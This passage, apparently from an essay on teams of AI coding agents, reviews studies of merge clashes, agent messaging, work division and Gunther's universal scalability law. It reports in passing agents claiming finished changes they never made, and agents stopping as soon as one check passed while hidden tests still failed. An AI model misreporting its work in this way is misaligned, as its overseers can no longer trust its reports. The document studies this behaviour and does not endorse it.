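Coherency problems explain only part of the difference between 0.88 and 1.36. Experiment 1 gave the teams a division of labour, which somebody normally has to work out. But the overwritten files show that a good part of the difference came from agents acting on outdated information. Nothing in the software prevented this, and a real project would normally have some protection against it.

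### Changes that work alone and fail together

Version-control systems such as Git detect when two people have changed the same lines, but not when changes in different places contradict each other. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes an example involving a shop's prices. One agent speeds up the program by storing each price after the first look-up, and makes the existing update function clear the stored price. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git combines them without a conflict. But after a bulk update changes a price from 100 to 80, the program still reports the stored 100, just as a processor can read an outdated value from its cache.

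To test how often this happens with agents, Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. While an agent wrote code that used one of Django's functions, a script changed that function. In 105 of 108 runs, the two changes failed together, although each passed its tests alone. When the agent received a short message describing the finished change, the two changes no longer clashed in 89 of 108 runs.

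Clashes were much rarer with real changes. Xia and colleagues had agents separately write both changes in each of 417 pairs of past Django changes, and only one of 834 runs showed a clash. However, developers had already reviewed the original changes and had probably made them compatible, while the other tasks were designed to cause clashes. We therefore still don't know how often agents clash in everyday work. The helpful message also described a finished change, and agents working at the same time can't normally provide such a description.

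Li and colleagues studied how to handle conflicting edits after agents have made them. Suppose a program fails to apply a discount, and either the pricing module or the checkout module could apply it. If one agent fixes the pricing module and another fixes the checkout module, each edit passes when tested alone, but together they apply the discount twice.

The researchers ran seven small repair tasks, six of them of this kind, for a total of 28 runs. In 11 runs the first edits clashed. Merging all the edits solved none of the 11. In one task, two agents kept adding or removing the same step at the same time, so the number of failed checks stayed at five. The researchers solved one of the 11 by accepting the merged program only if it failed fewer checks than before.

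*Verified merging* solved all 11. It tests each edit separately against the same starting program, then uses a graph of the dependencies between modules to find sets of edits that can't interact. It picks the set that repairs the most, and also tries all the edits together in case that works better. The graph must be reliable, because a missing dependency would let conflicting edits through. The method also takes extra work. A single agent also solved all 28 runs, and with the smaller of the two models tested it used about a quarter as much input and took about a third of the time.

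### Talking while working

Agents can try to prevent clashes by talking as they work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each agent in a pair a separate request for the same program. In some tasks, both requests changed the same code, and the program needed a design that satisfied both. In others, the agents had to agree on an interface, such as a function's name and the form of the data it returns. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests across 85 tasks.

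| Who did the work | Same code | Shared interface | Token cost on same-code tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two in parallel, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two in parallel, free to send messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two in parallel, told to announce and reconcile each change | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
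| Two in parallel, each also shown the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| Two, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Messages helped little, even though the agents discussed the disputed code in 88% of conversations on the same-code tasks and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. About a third of all messages went unread, and recipients read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Agents checked for messages mainly at the start of their work, when there was nothing to read yet, and at the end, when the design was already in place. Some agents that agreed on a design still produced changes that wouldn't merge, because one had renamed variables or each had left the merging to the other.

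Messages worked better when each agent knew the other's full request. The agents then usually settled who would write the disputed code, and runs where they did succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, which is reliable but means the work is no longer done in parallel.

In Khatua and colleagues' earlier test of 652 similar tasks, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced edits to the same lines but had no clear effect on success. Sometimes an agent promised a change and reported it finished but never made it, and its partner, working in a separate copy, could not check.

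A small follow-up on 46 tasks found success rates of 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added its own feature, some decline was unavoidable because more features had to work at once. But if the features had succeeded or failed independently, the rate for pairs would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the larger teams also got worse at fitting their work together.

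These two studies measured success and token use, not time, so they don't give a speedup. They also used tasks on which agents are likely to clash, so they show how hard it is for agents to reach agreement when they need to, but not how often they need to.

### Dividing the work where few dependencies cross

Coherency costs arise where one worker's part depends on another's, so a team can avoid many of them by giving closely linked parts to the same worker. Co-Coder, a system from Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, does this for programming projects. It looks for the division of files among agents that makes this total as small as possible:

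T = W + αC

W is the length of the longest chain in the resulting schedule, including the time a file waits because its agent is busy with another. C is the combined strength of the dependencies that cross from one agent to another, and α is the weight given to C.

Suppose a file of shared definitions takes 10 minutes to write, and two other files that use it take 30 minutes each. One agent needs 70 minutes, and C is zero. With two agents, the longest chain is 40 minutes, but one agent has to use definitions the other wrote. Splitting the work is worthwhile if αC for that dependency is less than the 30 minutes saved.

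Finding the best division of a large project is hard, so Co-Coder uses rules of thumb. A language model first drafts an outline of what each file defines and which other files it uses, and Co-Coder turns this into a graph. Each file that much of the project depends on, such as a list of constants, gets its own agent. Files that draw everything together go to a single agent. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining files so that most strong dependencies stay inside a group, and Co-Coder moves a file out of its group if this saves more time than it adds. Agents then start each file as soon as the files it needs are ready.

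Yang and colleagues compared Co-Coder with other ways of building the same projects, using the small model GPT-5 mini. On 18 projects based on real software libraries, Co-Coder was 2.10 times as fast as a single agent, cost 35% less, and passed 34% of the tests, compared with the single agent's 20%. Assigning one agent to each file was 1.56 times as fast as the single agent but cost 60% more. Claude Code's agent teams were about four times as fast but passed only 16% of the tests, so this isn't a true speedup. The times don't include running the tests.

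The drawback is that the project's structure limits how many agents can work separately. If nearly every file depends on nearly every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and a single agent does the work.

### Catching conflicts at the moment of writing

A team can also let agents work on linked files and catch clashes early. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system in which all agents work in one copy of the code. STORM extends the optimistic writes that Cursor tried on its task list. An agent can save a change only if none of the files it has read, including the one it is editing, has changed since it read them. Otherwise STORM rejects the change and returns the current text with a list of what is out of date. The agent can then redo the edit while its reasoning is still in context.

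Agents had to write the code for 16 Python libraries from scratch. With STORM, a manager and four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests. A single agent passed 66.4%, and agents working on separate copies that the manager merged afterwards passed 63.8%.

STORM's team produced better code than the single agent but took longer. Based on the published ratios of cost and time to test score, the team took about 13 hours and cost about $290 for all the libraries, while the single agent took about six and a half hours and cost about $66. The single agent had a step limit, so it may have stopped with work left to do. With two other models, STORM passed more tests in total than a single agent, but slightly fewer on the average library.

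Refusals also become more common as the team grows. By an indirect measure, 19% of attempted changes failed with four agents and 33% with eight. Some refusals are unnecessary. An agent that needs only one function in a file has to start again when somebody edits a different function in that file, much as two cores interfere with each other when they change different numbers in one cache block. Even so, raising the maximum from two agents to eight increased the average pass rate from 71% to 87%, for about twice the cost and the same elapsed time.

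### A coordinator or a shared file

If all messages go through a coordinator, N workers need N channels instead of N(N − 1)/2, so 100 workers need 100 instead of 4,950. The coordinator can also notice when two plans conflict. Mediratta and colleagues had one agent read both requests and give each request to a subagent. This setup succeeded on 58% of the same-code tasks, nearly as often as one agent doing everything, but used 1.58 times as many tokens.

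A coordinator creates a new queue, and because it passes on summaries, a detail has two chances to get lost. For a coordinator to help, the team has to actually send its messages through it. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in each team that it was the coordinator, but left the others free to message anyone. No team organised itself around that agent, and success didn't reliably improve.

A shared file can replace many messages, since an agent writes a decision down once and the others look it up when they need it. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through files, the teams wrote 42% fewer tokens on the task where each agent held part of a specification. They wrote 10% more on the task where agents passed work along a chain, because teams on that task were already exchanging most of their information through files before the rule.

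### Tolerating outdated information

Workers don't always need the latest version. Some large databases let their copies disagree for a while and reconcile them only when someone reads the data. A team of agents that shares updates once an hour instead of every ten minutes makes a sixth as many exchanges, but an agent may build on a wrong assumption for up to an hour.

This works well if information seldom changes or if mistakes are easy to repair, as Cursor's small errors were, but badly for decisions that much other work depends on. Mediratta and colleagues used a language model to repair conflicts after pairs of agents, unaware of each other, had finished. On the same-code tasks, this raised success only from 14% to 16% with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 9% to 19% on average with three other models. Having the second agent start after the first had finished raised success to 54% and 60% respectively,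 but then nothing ran in parallel. Agreeing on an interface before anyone starts also takes time, but only once.

### Starting from the same context

Copies can avoid long briefings by starting from the same conversation. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent doesn't see its parent's conversation, but a *fork* inherits all of it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The fork also reuses the stored results of processing that text, so starting one is cheaper than having a new agent read everything. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that copies the record of a run up to a chosen point without repeating any calls to models or tools.

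Forks start with identical information and then drift apart like any other copies. In the system that *ContextPipe* (2026) describes, the shared part is a frozen snapshot, so nothing the parent learns later reaches the child through it. Each fork also carries the whole conversation, whether or not it needs all of it. Ten forks of a 100,000-token conversation hold a million tokens in total, and reading stored text still costs about a tenth of the normal price with Claude Opus 4.8. Forks can also inherit errors, because a fork that checks its parent's work starts from the reasoning that produced that work.

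The system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) avoids reconciling copies by keeping only one. Several branches start from the same frozen files and work in isolation. The first to succeed replaces the original files with its version, and the system discards the others. This suits alternative attempts at one task, but not a job divided into parts, where every branch's work is needed.

### Training agents to work together

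Ho and Denain of Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would stop writing out each agent's role by hand and instead train models to decide how many subagents to start, how to divide a task and how to deal with conflicts. *E³-Orch* (2026) is a step in this direction. It trains an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, chooses an agent for each, and combines the results before deciding whether to continue.

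Agents seem to be getting better at some of this. The 2025 models in Khatua and colleagues' study often sent vague or inaccurate messages. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly wrote about the right things, and its main fault was reading messages too late, which looks like a habit that training could change. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The gains from dividing work are modest at present. On randomly chosen program-building tasks, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that subagents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, for up to 3.8 times the cost.

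This kind of training needs jobs whose combined result a computer can score. Programming has such jobs because tests can show whether two agents' changes work together. It is much harder to automatically score whether two agents' chapters of a report, or their halves of a research plan, rest on the same assumptions.

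## The universal scalability law: when more workers make a job slower

Coherency costs can make a large team slower than a small one. Amdahl's formula doesn't allow for this, because its speedup never falls as workers join. Neil Gunther, whose form of Amdahl's law appeared earlier, added a term that lets it fall. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, traces the result to a 1993 conference paper, where he called it the "super serial" model. He now calls it the *universal scalability law*:

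C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

C(N) is the throughput of N workers divided by the throughput of one, and for a fixed job it equals the speedup. The numerator N is the value C(N) would have without contention or coherency delays. The term σ(N − 1) represents contention and grows linearly with the number of workers. The term κN(N − 1) represents coherency and grows with the number of pairs of workers, so doubling a large team roughly quadruples it. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

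Gunther sorts computing jobs by whether modeling them requires the contention term (σ), the coherency term (κ), both or neither. Searching text in parallel requires neither, because the searches don't affect one another. Jobs that take turns using a lock require σ. Processors that keep passing the same data between their caches require κ. An online booking system, where many users change the same records, requires both.

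### Where the speedup peaks

The peak is easier to see in the time a job takes. Turning the formula upside down gives the time for N workers as a share of the time for one:

T(N)/T(1) = (1 − σ)/N + σ + κ(N − 1)

The first two parts come from Amdahl's law, and the third grows by κ with each extra worker. Adding a worker to a team of N saves about (1 − σ)/N² of the one-worker time and costs κ. The job is fastest where the two are equal, which gives the peak:

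N* = √((1 − σ)/κ)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, σ is 0.05 and κ is 0.001. Five hours of the work cannot be split, 95 can, and each extra worker adds six minutes spent keeping everyone's information consistent. The job finishes fastest with √950, or about 31, workers.

| Workers | Split work (hours) | Serial work (hours) | Coherency (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
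| 1 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 3.1 | 5 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 99.9 | 105 | 0.95 |

A hundred workers are slightly slower than ten, and a thousand are slower than one. The number of workers at which the group is only as fast as one worker is the square of the number at which it is fastest. In this example it is 950.

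The peak's location depends almost entirely on κ. Halving κ moves the peak from 31 workers to 44, while halving σ leaves it at 31 but raises the speedup there from 9.0 to 11.6.

### Who has to talk to whom

The term κ(N − 1) assumes that each worker spends time on every other worker. This assumption makes a large difference in the two examples of 16 agents in the section on coherency. When every agent spent a minute reading about each 15-minute change, the team's speedup was N/(1 + (N − 1)/15), which is Amdahl's formula with σ = 1/15 and has no peak. When every pair had to discuss each change for a minute, κ was 1/15 instead. That team is fastest with four agents, which are 2.2 times as fast as one.

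A tree of coordinators is another arrangement. If each coordinator passes news to ten others, three levels reach a thousand workers and four reach ten thousand, so the delay grows with the logarithm of N. Using the natural logarithm and the same constants, the time becomes

T(N)/T(1) = (1 − σ)/N + σ + κ ln N

An extra worker now costs only κ/N, and the peak moves to (1 − σ)/κ, or 950 workers, with a speedup of about 17.

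| Workers | No coherency cost (Amdahl) | Delay grows with ln N (tree) | Delay grows with N (Gunther) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 0.1 |

Past its peak, the tree of coordinators slows down so gradually that ten thousand workers are almost as fast as a thousand. But the formula leaves out the drawbacks of coordinators. Two workers in distant branches have to talk directly if a summary omits a detail they both need, and a queue for the top coordinator adds to σ.

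### Fitting the two constants

Nobody can read σ and κ off a job in advance. Analysts measure throughput with several team sizes, and software searches for the values whose curve passes closest to the measurements. Rearranging the law shows what the search looks for:

(N/C − 1)/(N − 1) = σ + κN

The left side is the Karp–Flatt measure. As the team grows, it stays constant under Amdahl's law and rises linearly with slope κ under Gunther's.

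For the lawyers checking contracts, the measure was 0.0625 with five lawyers and 0.158 with twenty. A line through the two points gives κ ≈ 0.0064 and σ ≈ 0.031. With these values, 12 lawyers would be fastest, finishing in 7.3 hours compared with the eight hours that twenty needed. But two measurements can't test a curve with two constants, and Gunther recommends at least six.

Even that many measurements can mislead if they stop too early. R-bloggers (2012) contains Gunther's reply to Robert Haas, who had applied the law to PostgreSQL, a database program. Haas measured throughput with 1 to 80 *clients*, programs sending requests at the same time, but fitted the curve only to the measurements up to 32 clients. The third column is calculated from the published throughputs, and the fourth from those fitted constants.

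| Clients | Measured speedup | Karp–Flatt measure | Curve fitted to 1–32 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.041 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 0.040 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 10.4 | 0.036 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 0.045 | 10.1 |
| 32 | 8.9 | 0.084 | 9.0 |
| 80 | 8.4 | 0.108 | 4.7 |

The measure doesn't rise at all up to 16 clients. Someone who stopped measuring there would have concluded that κ was zero and expected a speedup of about 15 with 32 clients. In fact, throughput peaked at 20 clients, and the speedup with 32 was 8.9. With data only up to 32 clients, one would have expected throughput to keep falling steeply, but it levelled off.

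The curve fitted to all 21 measurements peaks near 30 clients, where measured throughput had already dropped. Gunther took the gap as a hint that the database could do better. He argued that models are meant to raise such questions and that analysts trust their data too much. The next version of PostgreSQL, with faster locking, reached a plateau about five times as high as the old data suggested. But Gunther linked the poor fit to this improvement only afterwards. And if a poor fit always points to a fault in the system, no measurement can count against the law.

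The estimated peak also depends on how the model is fitted. A 1994 benchmark simulated up to 216 people using one server, and throughput was higher with 72 users than with 108. Choudhury (2012), in *Reevaluating "Evaluating Scalability Parameters"*, showed that Gunther's spreadsheet method still put the peak at 111 users, and proposed a correction that put it at 88. Möding (2022), in *Analyze System Scalability in R with the Universal Scalability Law*, fitted what appear to be the same seven measurements with different software and got 96.5. His version estimates the throughput of a single user as a third constant, which is useful when nobody has measured it. In this benchmark it had been measured at 65 tasks an hour, but the fit gave 90.

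A fit can also miss a peak that lies just beyond the data. In Möding's other example, an image-rendering program run on 1 to 64 processors, the best-fit κ is zero. But the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.0002, which would put the peak at about 66 processors.

### Different causes, the same curve

Fitted values of σ (contention) and κ (coherency) don't reliably separate time spent waiting from the work of staying consistent. In the section on contention, agents that shared one test machine at random times had speedups of 4.8, 8.3 and 10.0 with 5, 10 and 20 agents. Fitting the law to these three points gives a σ of about zero and a κ of about 0.003. The fitted curve peaks at 19 agents and predicts a speedup below 4 for 100 agents. The actual speedup with 100 agents is 10, and all the lost time is waiting. The opposite error is also possible, since the agents that read about every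 change never wait, but their reading time is counted in σ.

Gunther's analysis of PostgreSQL ran into this problem. From the curve fitted up to 32 clients, he inferred that throughput fell because of some pairwise exchange, and that this had to be something other than locking. But he later said that a version with faster locking made κ almost vanish. A lock is shared data that every core has to see correctly, so a busy lock can cause both contention and coherency delays.

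The writer of a 2009 post on Microsoft's developer site also criticized the law, though he thought it a useful check on optimism about parallel programs. He objected that κ lumps together every delay from communication and coordination, and that Gunther gave little help in estimating it beforehand or measuring it afterwards. Gunther concedes part of this on his page. He writes that the constants don't show what to fix, though the people who built the system may spot the problem once they know to look for one. He still holds that the relative sizes of the constants show whether contention or coherency is to blame, but the test-machine example contradicts this.

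### When σ comes out negative

Sometimes N workers are more than N times as fast as one. Gunther reported in Performance Dynamics' *Hotsos 2013* (2012) that people had told him the law failed on such data. The law can fit these data if σ is allowed to be negative. With σ = −0.03 and κ = 0.0005, for example, ten workers are 12.9 times as fast as one. The speedup peaks at 67 with 45 workers and falls below N with more than 60.

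Gunther compares such speedups to perpetual motion, because they seem to give more than the added capacity can supply. The usual explanation is a handicapped baseline, such as a single computer whose memory can't hold the data, or a single AI agent whose context window is too small for the job. A negative σ describes the resulting curve, but it can't be the serial share of the job, as σ is in Amdahl's law. If κ were zero, a σ of −0.03 would make the predicted speedup infinite at about 34 workers.

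### How universal the law is

Gunther gives two arguments for the formula. The first extends the model of machines and a repairman from the section on contention. Suppose all N machines break down at once, and each repair takes longer the more machines are waiting, as if the repairman had to compare every pair before starting. If each waiting machine adds c times the basic repair time, the throughput follows the universal scalability law exactly, with

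κ = cσ

Under this proof, κ is zero whenever σ is, so a system without contention can't have coherency delays. This conflicts with Gunther's own category of jobs that have coherency delays but no contention. He writes on his web page that the 1993 version linked κ to σ in this way, and that he removed the link in 2007 so that the law would suit clusters of separate computers. The 2008 proof restores the link. He also expects c, the ratio of κ to σ, to be less than 1, but it is 2.7 in the PostgreSQL curve fitted up to 32 clients.

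Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, acknowledge that the repairman's extra delay could in principle take any form. They make it grow in proportion to the queue because that reproduces the law. The proof therefore shows that one kind of queue follows the formula, but not that real queues are of that kind. It also covers only the worst case, in which requests are simultaneous.

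In the second argument, Gunther adds a delay for exchanges between pairs and shows that the speedup then has a single peak. He concludes that a quadratic denominator, one whose highest power of N is N², is both necessary and sufficient for a model of scalability. The proof shows that a quadratic denominator is sufficient to produce a peak, but it isn't necessary, because other denominators produce one too. The tree of coordinators has the denominator 1 + σ(N − 1) + κN ln N, which isn't quadratic, and its speedup peaks at 950 workers. A denominator with an N³ term would also produce a peak.

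Gunther calls the law "universal" to mean that it applies to any computer system, since nothing in the formula refers to a particular design. He likens it to Newton's law of gravitation, which Einstein's theory contains as a special case, and says that any more detailed model must likewise contain his law. But the tree formula contains Amdahl's law and not Gunther's. The comparison with Newton also overstates the law's generality, because the gravitational constant is the same for all bodies, while σ and κ have to be measured separately for each system. More modestly, the law is a simple curve that rises, flattens and falls, and it fits many systems reasonably well over the range that has been measured.

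### Teams of AI agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of AI agents in March 2026 and left Gunther's law to future work. Nobody seems to have published a fit of Gunther's law to such teams since. The nearest use is in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), in which Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues simulated robots that drive over a floor of black and white tiles and vote on which colour covers more of it. Larger groups are always more accurate if the robots can pass through one another, but if they get in one another's way, accuracy peaks and then falls as the group grows. The researchers use Gunther's formula for the second case.

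The formula may not suit AI agents, because it has no term for the one-off work of setting up a team, such as dividing up the job or having each agent read the background. With positive constants, once the speedup drops below 1, it stays below 1 as the team grows. Yet in the code-repair experiment, the speedup rose from 0.68 with four agents to 3.7 with 32. Möding's version with a third constant could fit the teams' results, but only with a single-agent speed several times lower than the real one.

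Bertalanič and Fortuna proposed a different law with two constants in June 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people in a group each contribute less than they do alone. It concerns agents that all answer the same question. If ten agents give the same answer because they share the same habits, their answers carry little more information than one. The *effective team size* is the number of independent answers that the team's answers are worth:

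N_eff = N / (1 + ρ(N − 1))

Here ρ measures how strongly the agents agree. This is Amdahl's formula with ρ in place of σ, so if ρ stays constant, the team's effective size never exceeds 1/ρ. Bertalanič and Fortuna let ρ change with team size as cN^(−β). If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but ever more slowly, and if β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N. A β of −1 would give Gunther's coherency term and a peak, but they allow only values from 0 to 1, so their curve never falls.

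The tests used teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies were worth about 1.2 independent answers. On mathematical word problems, debating copies were worth 1.8, while copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' were worth about 6. Mixing three model families raised the debaters' ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems.

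Constants fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with average errors of 5–12%. Predictions from the early PostgreSQL measurements would have been far less accurate, but this curve is easier to predict because it has no peak. A simpler version with constant ρ did nearly as well on two of the three model families.

Effective team size measures redundancy, not time. It can also be low because the agents all find the right answer and therefore agree. One reasoning model working alone scored 87% on the multiple-choice questions, and five debating copies of it gave the equivalent of 1.02 independent answers. The law also doesn't apply to 30 agents that each do a different part of a job, because they don't repeat one another's work.

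*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports rise-and-fall curves for accuracy rather than speed. Teams of two to eight copies of a model discussed a question for three rounds, each copy reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the final answer. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. The small versions became less accurate as soon as a second agent joined. The large versions' accuracy often peaked at around four agents and then declined, though on philosophy questions Llama's accuracy fell first and partly recovered with eight.

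More agents also meant more text to read, so the researchers added filler to make the discussions equally long. Accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew, which they take as evidence that the cause is coordination rather than text length. But each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times. In abstract algebra, with the padded discussions, teams of two, four and eight gave 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

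Accuracy peaked in these tests, but each added agent made the team slower because the agents spoke one at a time. A team of four needed 13 replies to produce an answer, and a team of eight needed 25.

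## Speed, score and cost: what adding AI agents achieves on realistic tasks

The scaling laws apply only if a team does a job to the same standard as one worker. A team of AI agents may write a better or worse program than one agent would, and it nearly always uses more tokens. Whether the extra agents are worthwhile therefore depends on what the comparison holds fixed, such as quality or token use.

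### Three ways to compare a team with one agent

Suppose one agent costs $5 an hour. The program it is building passes 60% of its tests after one hour and 70% after two, when the agent declares the job done. A team of five costs $20 an hour. Its program passes 70% of the tests after one hour and 72% after an hour and a half, when the team stops.

*At equal time*, the team is ahead, scoring 70% after an hour to the single agent's 60%. *At equal cost*, the team is probably behind, because the $10 that pays for the single agent's whole run pays for only half an hour of the team's, by which point it may have nothing that works. *At the agents' own stopping point*, the team scores 2 points more, finishes half an hour sooner and costs three times as much. This last comparison is closest to what a customer gets, but it depends on when agents decide that a job is done, so an agent that gives up too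 early looks fast and cheap.

The team's speedup is 2 for a score of 70%. For 72% it has no value, because the single agent never got there.

### Building whole programs

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhiheng Lyu, Chengyu Yin and Lingming Zhang make all three comparisons with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each task asks for a whole program, which is scored by tests the agents can't see. NL2Repo provides a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the original program, the *reference program*, which the agent can run to check whether its own program behaves the same way.

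One agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents at once. It typically started seven to ten. The researchers saved and scored the program every five minutes. The table gives averages for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for both the main agent and the subagents.

| | NL2Repo, one agent | NL2Repo, with subagents | ProgramBench, one agent | ProgramBench, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
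| Score after 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Score after 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Score after spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Final score | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Running time (minutes) | 26.6 | 19.3 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Cost | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |

On NL2Repo the team finished about 1.4 times as fast as one agent, but on ProgramBench it saved no time. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel start to pass early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The team's main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for an agent working alone.

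At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better on both benchmarks. The team did better only after spending about four times the average cost of a single-agent run.

When a smaller, cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ran the subagents, the team scored about 2 points lower than the single agent on both benchmarks. On ProgramBench, it took 28.3 minutes instead of 39.3 and cost 7% more, which someone in a hurry might accept. On NL2Repo, it was slower than the single agent and cost 70% more.

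Lyu and colleagues repeated the ProgramBench comparison with two later models. With GPT-6 Sol, adding subagents raised the score by 1.5 points at 3.1 times the cost, and the team took 24 minutes, compared with 18 for the single agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, adding subagents raised the score by 4.7 points at 2.6 times the cost, and the team took 52 minutes, compared with 61 for the single agent. More than half of the 4.7 points came from one task, on which the single agent scored 13% and the team 88%.

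Chance has a large effect on the score for any one task. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, more than subagents typically added. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the team was ahead in one repetition and behind in another. The average gain was positive with all three models, so it is probably real, but a programmer couldn't rely on it for any one program.

Results were similar for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on ten tasks from each benchmark. Subagents raised the average score on ProgramBench from 90.7% to 95.5%, at 3.1 times the cost, but did not raise it on NL2Repo.

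### Why subagents helped more on hard programs

On ProgramBench, subagents helped most with hard tasks, those where the original program is large. Lyu and colleagues ran 16 such tasks with each model. They also tried the single agent with an extra instruction to explore the reference program's whole interface before writing code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

| Model | One agent's score | Points added by subagents | Change in cost | Points added by the instruction | Change in cost |
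|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +275% | +6.7 | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +291% | +0.8 | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | +176% | −1.5 | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the gain came from checking, which one agent can do alone. The researchers read 17 of the single agent's runs, and in every one the agent stopped right after a check passed, although many hidden tests still failed. On a database tool called skeema, the agent's own tests never connected to a database. On another database tool, atlas, the agent scored 47% alone, 75% with the extra instruction and 77% with subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 88% on atlas alone, and subagents added 2 points.

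The gain from subagents seems to shrink as models improve, but the trend depends on how it is measured. The median gain across the 16 tasks went from 4.9 points to 6.7 and then 3.1. On ten of those tasks, the hard ones in the random sample, it rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4. The evidence is clearer that the newest model works longer before it stops, an average of 67 minutes compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and so leaves less for subagents to add.

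To see what difference remained when no agent stopped early, the researchers picked three hard tasks and told the agents to continue each time they finished. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team clearly won on one task, roughly tied on another and clearly lost on the third.

On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, the team finished 16 points ahead of the single agent. The team took 8.5 hours and cost $1,201, while the single agent took 20 hours and cost $260. The team was also clearly ahead at equal cost. The single agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team split its code into 22 files. Lyu and colleagues think modular code helped, but their evidence comes from three chosen tasks. Giving a single agent the team's instruction to divide the work into modules accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

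The team lost by 20 points on solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. Its main agent added an error check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, which occurs in every line that imports another file. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the mistake. In both setups, edits like this one, to code that every input passes through, caused most of the breakages that the researchers could explain, but the team's breakages were more frequent and more severe. The team also lost its reruns on solar, mostly on tests that those runs had never passed.

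In an extra run that rebuilt the interpreter for the language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. Some libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. That omission accounts for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

### Gains on divisible tasks and losses on sequential ones

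A team that uses three times as much computing as one agent may score higher for that reason alone. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving every setup the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They ran 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and one of five team structures.

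One structure was a single agent. In *independent* teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. *Centralized* teams had an orchestrator. In *decentralized* teams, every agent could message every other. *Hybrid* teams combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

The scores for each benchmark come from the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations, and a 2026 revision extended this to 260. The percentages in the last two columns are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks appears as an 81% increase.

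| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
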